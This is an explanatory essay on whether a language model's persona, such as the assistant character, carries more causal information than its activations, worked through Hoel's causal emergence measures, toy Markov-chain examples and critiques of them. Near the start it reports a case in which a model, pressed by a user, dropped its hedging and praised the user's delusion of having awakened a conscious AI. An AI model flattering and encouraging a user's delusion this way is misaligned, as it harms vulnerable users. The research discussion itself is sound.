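# How to test whether a language model's persona carries emergent causal information

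## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time, and the text usually reads as the speech of some character. Companies that build chat systems train them to play one character, a helpful assistant. We can describe such a system at any moment by the numbers inside the network and the words produced so far, or more coarsely by the character it is playing. According to theories of causal emergence, from the study of complex systems, a coarser description can sometimes carry more information about causes and effects than a detailed one. We don't yet know whether this is true of the characters of language models, but experiments could in principle tell us.

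*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user asked Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether it was conscious. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, the user held increasingly grandiose beliefs about "awakening" the model. The model hedged in its early replies, but the user kept pushing. By the time the user mentioned that family members were worried, the hedging had stopped, and the replies described the user as "touching the edges of something real" and praised them as a pioneer of a new kind of mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who ran their own experiments on the same conversation in *Where is the Mind?*, describe its end point as a distinct character that says it is conscious.

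The network computed each of the later replies from millions of activations. A natural way to explain those replies is that the character changed. The assistant would have taken the family's side, but by then the model was no longer speaking as the assistant. The question is whether the change of character was a cause of the later replies or only a summary of the activations that caused them.

### How a network produces a reply

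Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the probability of a whole text is the product P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on to the last token.

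The computation for a single token is called a forward pass. It turns the token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and sends this vector through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen 3 32B. Each layer adds to the vector, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + an attention term + a feed-forward term. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and the numbers computed during the pass activations. After the last layer, a final readout converts the vector into next-token probabilities. Apart from rounding errors, the same text and weights give the same activations, and randomness enters only when the next token is sampled.

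Earlier text comes in through the attention term. At each layer, every token produces a key vector, which works like an index entry, and a value vector, which holds the content. The network compares a later token's query with the stored keys and adds up the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches. Software can store the old keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them, because earlier steps have already produced them (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). Beckmann and Butlin count what passes through this cache in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model. With 8 sets of keys and values for each of 100 earlier positions in each of 80 layers, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links, each carrying 128 numbers.

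So the next reply depends on much more than the current vector. In a model with 64 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers, the residual stream alone contains 320 million numbers for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

### Personas and the level below them

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network trained to predict human text learns to simulate the people and characters who appear in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and in their view its traits are key to how the finished system behaves. They call all these simulated characters personas. Beckmann and Butlin use the word more strictly, for a stable profile of dispositions that one can recognise again elsewhere and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Their sense is better for a causal test, because an experimenter needs something stable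 enough to measure. A model will imitate Charles Darwin on request, but Beckmann and Butlin do not count this as a Darwin persona, because the imitation is a shallow profile on top of a deeper one.

A causal model that includes a persona needs a variable for it. This variable might have two values (assistant or not), a dozen values, or a continuous range. Lu and colleagues used a continuous scale, the Assistant Axis, which is a direction in the space of activations. Directions like this are called persona vectors. Their strength tracks a character trait, and an experimenter can change the trait by adding them to the activations.

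Whatever form the variable takes, the activations fix its value. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, write this relation as z = f(x), where x is the detailed state of the network and z is a summary of it. The rule f is a coarse-graining, which means that it assigns many detailed states to the same summary value. Two conversations with identical activations must therefore have the same persona, but activations can also change in many ways, such as with a new topic or language, without changing the persona. Each activation state that f assigns to "assistant" is a realiser of that value.

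Temperature has the same relation to the molecules in a room, and Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, uses this example to argue that the higher level can be the better place to look for causes. Suppose a thermostat reads 20°C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the molecules was not, because a vast number of other arrangements would have produced the same one. The arrangement is therefore a poor answer to the question of what caused the reading. Hoel grants that someone who knew the arrangement could in theory have predicted the reading, but argues that there is more to causation than prediction.

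In writing about language models, "emergence" most often refers to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, which differs from its use here. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to that common usage. They use the word for coarse-grained descriptions that screen off the detail beneath them, so that someone who has the coarse description needs little else to predict what the system will do. Hoel's criterion for causal emergence is stricter still, because he requires the higher level both to be a valid description of the lower one and to score better on some measure of causation.

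### Entropy, mutual information and intervention

The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, or the uncertainty about it, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a machine shows the result of a fair coin flip X on a screen Y, but shows the wrong face one time in ten. The screen has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing how the coin landed leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the screen, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

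The coin tells us exactly as much about the screen as the screen does about the coin, so mutual information on its own cannot separate cause from effect. For that one needs the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Writing do(X = x) means reaching into the system and setting X to x, regardless of what would normally have determined it, and then letting everything else run. Place the coin heads up by hand, and the screen shows heads with probability 0.9. Force the screen to show heads, and the coin is still heads with probability only 0.5. (Someone who merely sees heads on the screen should put the probability that the coin landed heads at 0.9, which is why seeing and doing need different notation.)

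The original measure of causal emergence uses the mutual information between interventions and their effects. The result depends on the intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each value that the experimenter might set. If the experimenter always places the coin heads up, the mutual information is zero, even though the machine works as before.

### Why the question matters

Some philosophers hold that a thing is real only if it makes a causal difference. On that view, anyone who wants to locate minds in personas needs to show that personas make such a difference. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several places where a mind might be, if language models have minds at all. One is the model as it runs through a single conversation. They add two candidates of their own: the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, and the machinery within a model that produces a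 given persona wherever it appears. If the first of these two is right, the conversation with Qwen contained two minds, one after the other. Neither proposal is plausible if a persona is only a label that readers attach to text, and Beckmann and Butlin spend much of the paper arguing that personas rest on identifiable directions in the network that shape behaviour across contexts.

The standing objection to such proposals is the causal exclusion argument from the philosophy of mind, according to which a higher-level cause looks redundant if the lower level already suffices for every effect. The argument is unusually strong for language models, because anyone who has the weights and activations can compute the next-token probabilities without mentioning a character. Hoel replies that coarse-graining can lower uncertainty about causes and effects even when the higher level is fully reducible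 to the lower one, and that one can measure how much the uncertainty falls.

The answer also matters in practice, because Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the psychology of AI assistants in roughly human terms. That advice has a basis in how the systems work if the causal relationships are strongest at the persona level. Otherwise, it may still be good advice, but only as a convenience.

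### Prediction, control and emergence

It is easy to slide between three claims about personas, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest claim is that the persona predicts behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role to play and then, one turn later, a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end of their axis, the more often the model complied, though the correlation was moderate. A persona could predict replies without causing any of them. The instruction to play a demon, for example, was still in the conversation when the harmful request arrived, and it could have caused both the first reply's position on the axis and the compliance.

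There is fairly good evidence for a stronger claim, that changing the persona changes behaviour. Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about consciousness with the same user messages while keeping the activations from falling below a set level on the axis, and the replies no longer encouraged the user's delusion. In a small preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the part of the cache that came from the model's earlier replies. After the edit, the model identified itself as a language model instead of a "ghost in the machine". Marks and colleagues cite similar steering experiments when they call persona representations "causal determinants" of the Assistant's behaviour, which seems fair. But all these interventions changed activations. A sceptic can accept the results and still say that activations caused the replies, that some of them happen to lie along a direction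 people find easy to name, and that the name adds nothing to the explanation.

The sceptic rejects the claim that the persona level carries more causal information than the level below. Only if it does should we call that information emergent. The claim compares two levels, so no experiment on the persona alone can establish it.

A persona can perfectly predict and control the character of a model's replies and still carry less causal information than the underlying activation states. Consider a toy network with four activation states, each of which always produces a different reply. Two of the replies are in the assistant's character and two are in the character that says it is conscious, so the states can be grouped into two matching personas. The persona then predicts the character of the reply without error, and switching the persona switches the character. But if an experimenter sets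 the four states equally often, they share 2 bits of information with the replies, while the two personas, set equally often, share only 1 bit.

For the persona to carry more causal information than the lower level, the lower level has to contain noise or redundancy that the grouping removes. In Hoel's example, an incoming signal can reliably make a neuron fire, even though random motion leaves the exact exchange of ions unsettled. Something similar is plausible for the drifted conversation. Sampling leaves the exact wording of a reply to chance, and many activation states would have led to the same general kind of reply, but it may have been close to certain that the reply would flatter the user. This is a guess until someone has measured both levels.

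Work on other summaries of activations has the same gap. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a small network to compress a language model's activations into 128 numbers. These compressed states, which are not personas, predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) early in a response, and steering towards chosen states changed how the model reasoned. The results are evidence of prediction and control, but a summary can provide both without any causal gain over the activations.

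### Five decisions

Anyone who wants to make the comparison has to settle five things, and a different choice on any of them could change the verdict.

1. The measure, that is, which quantity counts as causal information. Hoel's earlier theory used a quantity in bits that grows with the number of states a level has. The 2025 version drops that size term, and Hoel gives an eight-state example in which the new score registers emergence and the old one does not.

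2. The levels. The experimenter has to say what belongs to the lower-level state, how long a time step lasts and what counts as the effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the activations at one middle layer for the whole text so far; one could equally take the full cache, or only the tokens. Since a forward pass is not random, the choice of effect (later activations, the next token, an entire reply) largely decides how much noise there is for a persona to remove.

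3. The map from activations to the persona variable. A cut-off on the Assistant Axis would be one such map and a trained classifier another. Lu and colleagues themselves think it likely that a single straight direction misses part of what the Assistant is.

4. The interventions: how to set each level to a value, and with what probabilities. It is tempting to treat this as part of the map, but *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) keeps the two apart, because interventions enter the definition of the measure and play no part in the coarse-graining. Two laboratories could agree on exactly which activations count as "assistant" and still report different scores. There is also a difficulty peculiar to the higher level, which is that nobody can set a persona without choosing some realiser of it.

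5. The decision rule, meaning how large a gain counts as a yes, with what margin of error and against which rival groupings of the same activations. Hoel raises the possibility that large systems with enough structure always have some coarse-graining with a near-perfect score. If so, it would be no great discovery that some higher level beats the activations, and a persona would have to beat other groupings too, under a rule that the experimenter wrote down before seeing the data.

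## Effective information and the CP score

Both versions of Hoel's theory start from a table of transition probabilities for a Markov chain, which is a system that is always in one of n states and whose chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current one. The table has a row for each current state c, and the row lists the probability of every next state e. In the theory, these probabilities describe the results of interventions, so each entry is the probability that e follows when an experimenter sets the system to c.

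### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi set out the original theory in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Their measure of causation was effective information (EI), the mutual information between interventions and effects when the experimenter sets every state equally often:

EI = H(E) − H(E|C)

Here C is the state the experimenter sets, E is the state that follows, and H(E|C) is the average entropy of the rows.

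Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares three chains of four states. In one, each state always leads to a different successor, and EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. In another, every state is equally likely to lead to any of the four, and EI is zero. In the third, states 1 and 2 each lead at random to 1, 2 or 3, while states 3 and 4 always lead to 4, and EI is 1 bit. Part of the missing bit is lost to noise, because states 1 and 2 do not determine what comes next. The rest is lost because states 3 and 4 have the same effect, so someone who finds the system in state 4 cannot tell which of them it came from.

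Two coefficients between 0 and 1 separate these losses:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when there is no noise. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states are equally likely overall, and 1 when every state leads to the same successor. In the in-between chain H(E|C) is 0.79 bits and H(E) is 1.79 bits, which makes determinism 0.60 and degeneracy 0.10. Later papers often use specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, so that a higher number is better for both coefficients. The formulas combine into

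EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

and for this chain that is 2 × 0.5, or 1 bit.

The factor log₂ n gives a description with more states a higher EI when determinism and degeneracy are equal. Hoel defended it in 2016 by comparing a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings, each giving its bulb a different brightness. Both work perfectly, with determinism 1 and degeneracy 0, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. Hoel argued at the time that a good measure should capture this difference because the dial has that much more causal influence.

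### How a coarser description can win

Scoring a higher level requires grouping the states and computing a smaller table whose rows and columns are the groups. This requires a rule for setting the system to a group. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) chooses each group equally often and, within the chosen group, each member equally often. A group's row is then the average of its members' rows, with the probabilities of landing in the same group added together. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the degree of causal emergence as the higher level's EI minus the lower level's.

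Grouping states can raise EI, even though it discards detail and lowers the maximum possible EI. Varley and Hoel (2021) explain how in *Emergence as the conversion of information*. Measured in bits, determinism is log₂ n minus the average noise, where n is the number of states. Grouping always reduces log₂ n, but it can reduce the noise by more. It can also raise EI by merging states that lead to the same place, which lowers degeneracy.

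*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) describes an example from Hoel with two groups of ten neurons. A firing neuron in group A usually makes one neuron in group B fire, but which one is close to random. If six neurons fire in A, about six will fire in B, so the number firing in A is a good predictor of the number firing in B. Knowing which neurons fire in A is little help in predicting which fire in B, because there are so many possible sets of six.

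The mathematics is that of error-correcting codes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a noisy channel can carry messages reliably if the sender uses only some of the possible signals or treats several as equivalent. Hoel illustrates this with a chain of four states. Each of the first three leads at random to any of the three, and the fourth always leads to itself. Someone who uses all four states as signals tries to send 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 bits get through. If the sender treats the first three states as a single signal, each step carries just 1 bit, and it always arrives. A message of 12 bits takes 6 steps with the first code and arrives full of errors. With the second it takes 12 steps and arrives intact. EI is 0.81 bits for the four states and 1 bit for the two groups, so on the 2013 theory the grouping is causally emergent. (Grouping also changes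 how often the experimenter sets the fourth state, from a quarter of the time to half, and critics of uniform interventions object to this.)

Causal emergence doesn't require noise. Hoel also describes a network of six AND gates, which switch on only if both of their inputs are on. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states lead to the same next state, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits. The best grouping has no degeneracy and an EI of 3 bits. A language model's forward pass is also deterministic, but a persona could still have higher EI than the underlying activations if many activation states lead to the same result.

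In some systems, no grouping can raise EI. If all rows of the table contain the same probabilities in different orders, and all columns have the same sum, then setting every state equally often already transmits the most information possible. Hoel concludes that the lower level is always the best causal model of such a symmetric system.

It is unclear how much this should trouble a reductionist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to find anything in one of Hoel's essays that even the most orthodox reductionist would dispute.

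### Causal Emergence 2.0

The newer theory, published in a journal as Hoel (2026), *Quantifying emergent complexity*, starts from two properties of a single cause and effect. The sufficiency of c for e is P(e|c), the probability that e follows when the experimenter sets c. The necessity of c for e is 1 − P(e|not c), where P(e|not c) is the probability that e follows when the experimenter sets another state instead. A cause with high sufficiency reliably produces its effect, and if its necessity is also high, the other states rarely produce that effect.

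*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) supports building on sufficiency and necessity. It reviews more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology and statistics, and almost all of them combine the two properties in some way. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, proposed P(e|c) − P(e|not c), which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus one. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure divides this difference by the necessity. Comolatti and Hoel then applied the measures to a chain of 16 states that always jumps back and forth between two groups of eight. Every measure gave the higher level a better score in at least some cases, mostly where the lower level was noisy or convergent, and EI was the most conservative of them. This shows that emergence is not specific to EI, but not how common it is, because they built the chain so that its higher level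 was perfectly reliable however noisy the lower level became.

The CP score (for "causal primitives") puts the two properties into one number for a whole level. One version averages sufficiency and necessity over all transitions, adds them and subtracts 1. The other uses their counterparts from information theory:

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

Substituting the definitions gives CP = EI / log₂ n. This second version is therefore the old measure without its size term, and the 2013 theory already included it under the name "effectiveness". The light switch and the dial both score 1. Hoel now compares levels by CP instead of EI.

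The comparison follows a path of groupings that starts with the individual states and merges some of them at each step, never splitting a group. Each step's contribution is the change in CP from the step before, and the total gain is the degree of causal emergence. Hoel gives the example of a chain of eight states in which four behave identically. CP is 0.66 for the individual states, rises with each merger among those four, and reaches 1 when they form a single group, after which further merging adds nothing. When there is no prior reason to prefer a path, Hoel chooses the longest valid path to the grouping with the highest CP, or to the least coarse such grouping if several tie.

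A valid path contains only groupings that pass a consistency check, described in detail in the preprint of Causal Emergence 2.0. In this check, random walkers start from every state and take five steps, once in the detailed chain and once in the grouped one. Hoel discards the grouping if the grouped chain predicts the walkers' distribution over groups with any error. The check makes sense for chains whose probabilities are exact, but almost every grouping would fail it if the probabilities were estimated from data, so applying it to personas would require some tolerance for error.

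CP cannot exceed 1, so the gain is at most 1 minus the lower level's score. One can calculate this upper bound without trying any groupings. If the lower level is already free of noise and convergence, its score is 1 and a persona can add nothing. Hoel suggests that for many systems the bound may also be a fair estimate of the actual gain, but exceptions are easy to find, including the persona example below.

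Hoel also measures how evenly the gains spread along the path, and calls the result emergent complexity. In two otherwise similar systems of eight states, emergent complexity was 1.67 bits in the one where most of the gain came at the last merger and 2.56 bits in the one where intermediate groupings contributed more. For a language model, such a spread would mean that finer distinctions, such as between a formal and a playful assistant, also contribute causally.

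### From one path to all groupings

A single path leaves out nearly all the ways of grouping the states. The number of these groupings, or partitions, grows very fast, from 52 for five states to 4,140 for eight. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all partitions. They calculate CP for every partition and credit each one only with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among the finer partitions whose groups can be merged to form it, or with zero if it doesn't exceed it.

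Most partitions are bad. In an example with six states, CP is 0.63 for the individual states. Grouping them into three appropriate pairs raises it to 0.84, because the states in each pair mostly lead to states in the same pair. Another partition lowers it to 0.13. Both partitions have three groups, so the difference comes entirely from which states are grouped together. In a chain of five states, only five of the 52 partitions contribute. The largest contribution comes from the one that separates the starting state, the two states of a cycle and the two end states, which is how a person would naturally divide the system. Jansma and Hoel can also design chains in which only one grouping above the individual states contributes.

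Unlike the earlier work, this version doesn't require partitions to be consistent. Dropping the requirement makes it easier to use on a real network, but it also allows groupings that misdescribe how the system behaves over several steps. Jansma and Hoel report that checking for consistency made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

### A conversation with two personas

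Suppose a conversation is always in one of eight states. The model speaks as the assistant in four of them and as the character that says it is conscious in the other four. The four states of each persona differ only in details such as wording. At each step, the persona stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The next state is equally likely to be any of the resulting persona's four states.

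Every row of the table therefore contains 0.225 four times, for the states of the current persona, and 0.025 four times, for the others. Overall the eight next states are equally likely, so H(E) is 3 bits. The uncertainty that remains once we know the current state has two parts: 0.469 bits about whether the persona switches, and 2 bits about which of four states comes next. H(E|C) is thus 2.469 bits, and

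EI = 3 − 2.469 = 0.531 bits

CP = 0.531 / 3 = 0.177

Now group the states by persona. The table shrinks to two rows, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). H(E) is 1 bit and H(E|C) is 0.469 bits, which gives

EI = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

CP = 0.531 / 1 = 0.531

Under the 2013 theory, there is no causal emergence here because EI is the same at both levels. Grouping removed 2 bits of noise but also lowered the maximum by 2 bits. Under the newer theory, causal emergence is 0.354. All of it comes from dividing the same 0.531 bits by 1 instead of 3, and it is disputed whether this is a fair way to compare levels. The version of CP that uses sufficiency and necessity gives a larger gain, from 0.09 to 0.64. In a published example of the same design, with two blocks of four states, Hoel finds that CP rises from 0.14 to 0.41.

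The table below compares the two levels with some other ways of grouping the eight states. Specificity is 1 in every row, so CP equals determinism.

| Grouping | Groups | H(E\|C), bits | EI, bits | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate states | 8 | 2.469 | 0.531 | 0.177 |
| Two pairs within each persona | 4 | 1.469 | 0.531 | 0.266 |
| The two personas | 2 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Three states of one persona with one of the other | 2 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
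| Two states of each persona in both groups | 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

No other partition scores higher than the personas. The current state affects the next one only through the persona, and a two-valued signal that is wrong one time in ten can carry at most 0.531 bits, so EI can't exceed 0.531 under any grouping. With two or more groups the divisor is at least 1, so the score can't exceed 0.531 either. The gain falls far short of its ceiling of 1 − 0.177 = 0.823 because the persona itself switches one time in ten, and no grouping can remove that uncertainty.

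The CP score is very sensitive to grouping mistakes. Putting one state of each persona in the wrong group lowers CP from 0.531 to 0.029, well below the score of the ungrouped states. A classifier that mislabelled a quarter of the conversation states in this way could hide a real persona effect almost completely.

The consistency check would catch that error, because the chance of staying in a group would depend on which of its members the conversation was in. The half-and-half grouping in the last row would still pass, because the chance of landing in each group is one half from all eight states. The grouped table therefore predicts the group frequencies perfectly, even though the current group has no influence on the next one. So consistency, which is closely related to closure, is not evidence of causal strength.

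Under the extension to all partitions, the persona grouping gets less credit. The best finer partition has three groups, with one persona merged completely and the other split in two, and its CP is 0.302. The persona grouping is credited only with the 0.229 it adds to that. A report of causal emergence therefore has to state its baseline, since the same system scores 0.354 or 0.229 depending on which one is used.

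This example is unusual in that the objection to uniform interventions doesn't apply. The personas have the same number of states, so setting each persona half the time is the same as setting each of the eight states equally often, and the distributions at the two levels match.

### What the calculations take as given

Every number in this section comes from a complete table of transition probabilities. Jansma and Hoel restrict their analysis to causal models that are "already known in their entirety". They assume that the lower level is well defined, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that no hidden factor influences both states. Comolatti and Hoel list needing to know all the transition probabilities as an important limitation. The systems are also tiny. Jansma and Hoel could try every partition only for their smallest chains. Their largest networks, which they analysed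 with a search that samples promising mergers, had 40 states.

A language model does not come with such a table. Its activations are hundreds of millions of numbers rather than a short list of states, and a conversation never returns to exactly an earlier state because the text keeps growing. The network gives exact probabilities for the next token, but not for moving from one kind of conversation state to another over a whole reply. Researchers have to decide what the states are before they can estimate those probabilities.

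## The dispute over intervention distributions and normalisation

An experimenter who knows every transition probability must still decide how often to set each state. Hoel's rule is to set all the states of a level equally often, which leads to a different experiment at each level if the groups differ in size. Suppose seven states belong to the assistant and one to another persona. Choosing evenly among states sets the other persona one time in eight, while choosing evenly among personas sets it half the time. Critics say that gains in EI come from this change of experiment and not from anything the higher level does.

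### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, a blog post from June 2017, works through a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 stays where it is. If the experimenter sets all eight equally often, the next state is 1 seven times in eight and 8 otherwise. There is no noise, so the information that the current state carries about the next one is simply the entropy of the next state:

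7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

Suppose states 1 to 7 are grouped as A, and state 8 is called B. Each of the two new states always leads to itself. Setting A and B equally often therefore raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, so the grouping is causally emergent on the 2013 theory.

Aaronson calls this a normalisation issue, because the experimenter set B one time in eight in the first calculation and half the time in the second. Aaronson thinks a fair comparison should derive the higher-level distribution by coarse-graining the lower-level one. A then has probability 7/8 and B has 1/8, and both levels carry 0.54 bits. One can also match the distributions from the top down, by keeping B at one half and dividing the other half evenly among states 1 to 7. Both levels then carry 1 bit, so the gain disappears with either method.

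Hoel partly anticipated the objection in 2016, when he wrote that nature might drive a system with a distribution that is uniform at some higher level. Aaronson replied that unknown causes could produce many other distributions, so there is no particular reason to favour this one.

### Why matching rules out a gain in bits

Aaronson's argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It says that processing a signal can lose information about the signal's source but can never add any. Let C be the detailed state that the experimenter sets and E the detailed state that follows. Let M be the group that contains C, and N the group that contains E. Since C fixes M and E fixes N, the information splits up exactly:

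I(C;E) = I(M;E) + I(C;E|M)

I(M;E) = I(M;N) + I(M;E|N)

The term I(C;E|M) is what the exact state adds for someone who already knows its group. I(M;E|N) is what the first group reveals about the details of the effect, beyond the group that the effect falls in. Putting the two lines together gives

I(M;N) = I(C;E) − I(C;E|M) − I(M;E|N)

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the higher level can at best equal the lower one.

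The proof needs a single joint distribution over all four variables, which matching provides. Matching also determines how to average the rows of a group, with each member weighted by how often the lower-level experimenter sets it. If that experimenter sets all states equally often, the members are weighted equally, as in Hoel's calculations.

Any rise in EI under coarse-graining must therefore come from a change in the intervention distribution. This includes the error-correction example, where merging three noisy states raised EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. If the experimenter sets the fourth state a quarter of the time at both levels, EI at the higher level is also 0.81 bits.

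### A persona with unequal groups

This problem did not arise in the earlier conversation with two personas because each had four states. Now suppose the assistant has seven states and the other persona has one. As before, the persona stays the same with probability 0.9, and each of the resulting persona's states is equally likely to come next.

If the experimenter sets the eight states equally often, the next state belongs to the assistant with probability 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The entropy of the next persona is then 0.722 bits. Knowing the current persona reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the current persona carries 0.253 bits of information about the next. In this toy example, the exact state predicts no more than the persona does, so the information between the detailed states is also 0.253 bits.

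If the experimenter sets the two personas equally often, the higher level carries 0.531 bits, up from 0.253 bits with matched distributions. Under the 2013 theory, this gives causal emergence of 0.278 bits, whereas with matched distributions the gain is zero. The persona has the same influence on the next persona in both calculations. The only difference is how often the experimenter sets the rarer persona.

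### CP under matched distributions

The CP score survives matching, but for a reason that limits what it can show. With uniform interventions, its determinism and specificity form is EI divided by log₂ n. The two entropies combine in the same way when the experimenter sets the states unevenly, so for any intervention distribution

CP = [H(E) − H(E|C)] / log₂ n = I(C;E) / log₂ n

Matching the distributions prevents the numerator from rising, so any gain in CP comes from the smaller divisor. In the toy persona example, CP is 0.253/3 = 0.084 at the lower level and 0.253/1 = 0.253 at the matched higher level.

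Hoel offers a matched comparison of this kind as an advantage of the newer theory. The example has eight states in two blocks of four, and at first each state leads at random to a member of its own block. Hoel uses the long-run distribution of states at the lower level and its coarse-grained version at the higher level. When each block becomes a single state, CP still rises but EI doesn't, because both levels carry 1 bit and the divisor in the identity falls from 3 to 1. Hoel then gradually raises the probability that each state leads to itself. When that probability reaches 1, the lower level carries 3 bits and the higher level still carries 1, but both have a CP of 1.

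A description can score higher on CP while carrying far less information. Suppose a lower level of 1,000 binary features passes on 500 of a possible 1,000 bits, and a two-valued persona passes on 0.6 of a possible 1 bit. The lower level scores 0.5 and the persona scores 0.6. With a lower level of this size, the persona scores higher whenever it passes on more than a thousandth as much information as the lower level does.

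CP is still meaningful as a measure of efficiency, the share of a level's possible distinctions that make a reliable difference to what happens next, and it's reasonable to want a higher-level description to be efficient. But a CP gain under matched distributions shows only that the persona level is more efficient, not that it carries more causal information.

The inequality doesn't apply to the version of CP built from sufficiency and necessity, because that version isn't a mutual information. In the persona toy, it is 0.091 for the eight states when the experimenter sets them equally often. It rises to 0.640 for the two personas, whether the experimenter sets them equally often or in a seven-to-one ratio, and this gain doesn't come from an explicit divisor.

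Part of the difference comes from a change of target. At the lower level a cause has to produce an exact next state, while at the higher level it only has to produce a persona. If the next persona is the effect at both levels, average sufficiency is 0.82 at both, because the current persona predicts the next one as well as the exact state does. The remaining difference is in necessity, which is 0.34 for exact states and 0.82 for personas. If the conversation had not been in one particular assistant state, it would probably have been in one of the other six, and the reply would most likely still have been the assistant's.

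This is a numerical version of Hoel's thermostat argument. Matching does not remove the gain, but the gain depends on which alternatives count. If "not this state" means "a state of the other persona", necessity is 0.82 at the lower level too, and the gain disappears. Someone who thinks that near-duplicates of an exact state are rival candidates for the cause will accept the gain. A reductionist can reply that dividing a cause into finer states has only added duplicates to the list of alternatives.

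### Ambiguous interventions

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise two objections to the 2016 version of the theory beyond the fairness of the comparison. They argue that the theory allows ambiguous interventions on higher-level variables, and they show that coarse-graining before skipping a time step can give a different result from coarse-graining afterwards. They attribute both problems to averaging and to a maximum-entropy (uniform) distribution that is not part of the system under study.

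*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives total cholesterol as one example of ambiguity. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of HDL, which lowers the risk of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it, so different mixtures can produce the same total and have quite different effects. Suppose one mixture with a total of 200 carries a 5% risk and another with the same total carries a 15% risk. Setting total cholesterol to 200 leaves the choice of mixture open. Averaging the two equally gives a risk of 10%, but a drug that always produced the same mixture would lead to a risk of either 5% or 15%. The 10% figure describes an experiment that sets each mixture half the time, and there may be no reason to care about that experiment.

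Causal research often averages over differences, and much of this is harmless. A drug's average effect is still meaningful even if the drug works better in some patients than in others. The cholesterol case is worse, a reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee explained, because causal models assume that the effect of a variable's value doesn't depend on how that value was brought about, and in this case it does.

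A search for the highest EI often rejects groupings that combine opposing effects, but not always. Another reviewer was less worried because, if HDL and LDL work against each other, adding them together should lower the measured causal power and lead the search to reject the sum. However, *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reworks a three-state chain that critics had used against Hoel's theory, and finds that the grouping with the highest EI merges two states with dissimilar effects. The result in that chain also depends on whether coarse-graining comes before or after letting time pass.

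The same thing can happen with personas. Suppose the assistant persona has two states, steady and wavering. The model always remains the assistant after the steady state, but switches to the other persona with probability 0.2 after the wavering state. If the next state is an assistant state, it is steady with probability 0.7. The other persona has a single state, which the model never leaves.

EI is 0.730 bits for the three separate states and 0.758 bits with the two assistant states grouped. No other grouping does as well, so maximising EI selects the assistant as a unit. But "set the persona to assistant" is now ambiguous, because the probability of a switch is 0 or 0.2 depending on the realiser, and the grouped table lists only the average, 0.1. Over two steps, the grouped table predicts a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that the model is still the assistant. The detailed chain, started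 equally often from the two assistant states, gives 0.846, because the conversations that remain with the assistant are mostly in the steady state after the first step. With matched distributions, grouping also lowers EI, from 0.730 to 0.658 bits, instead of raising it.

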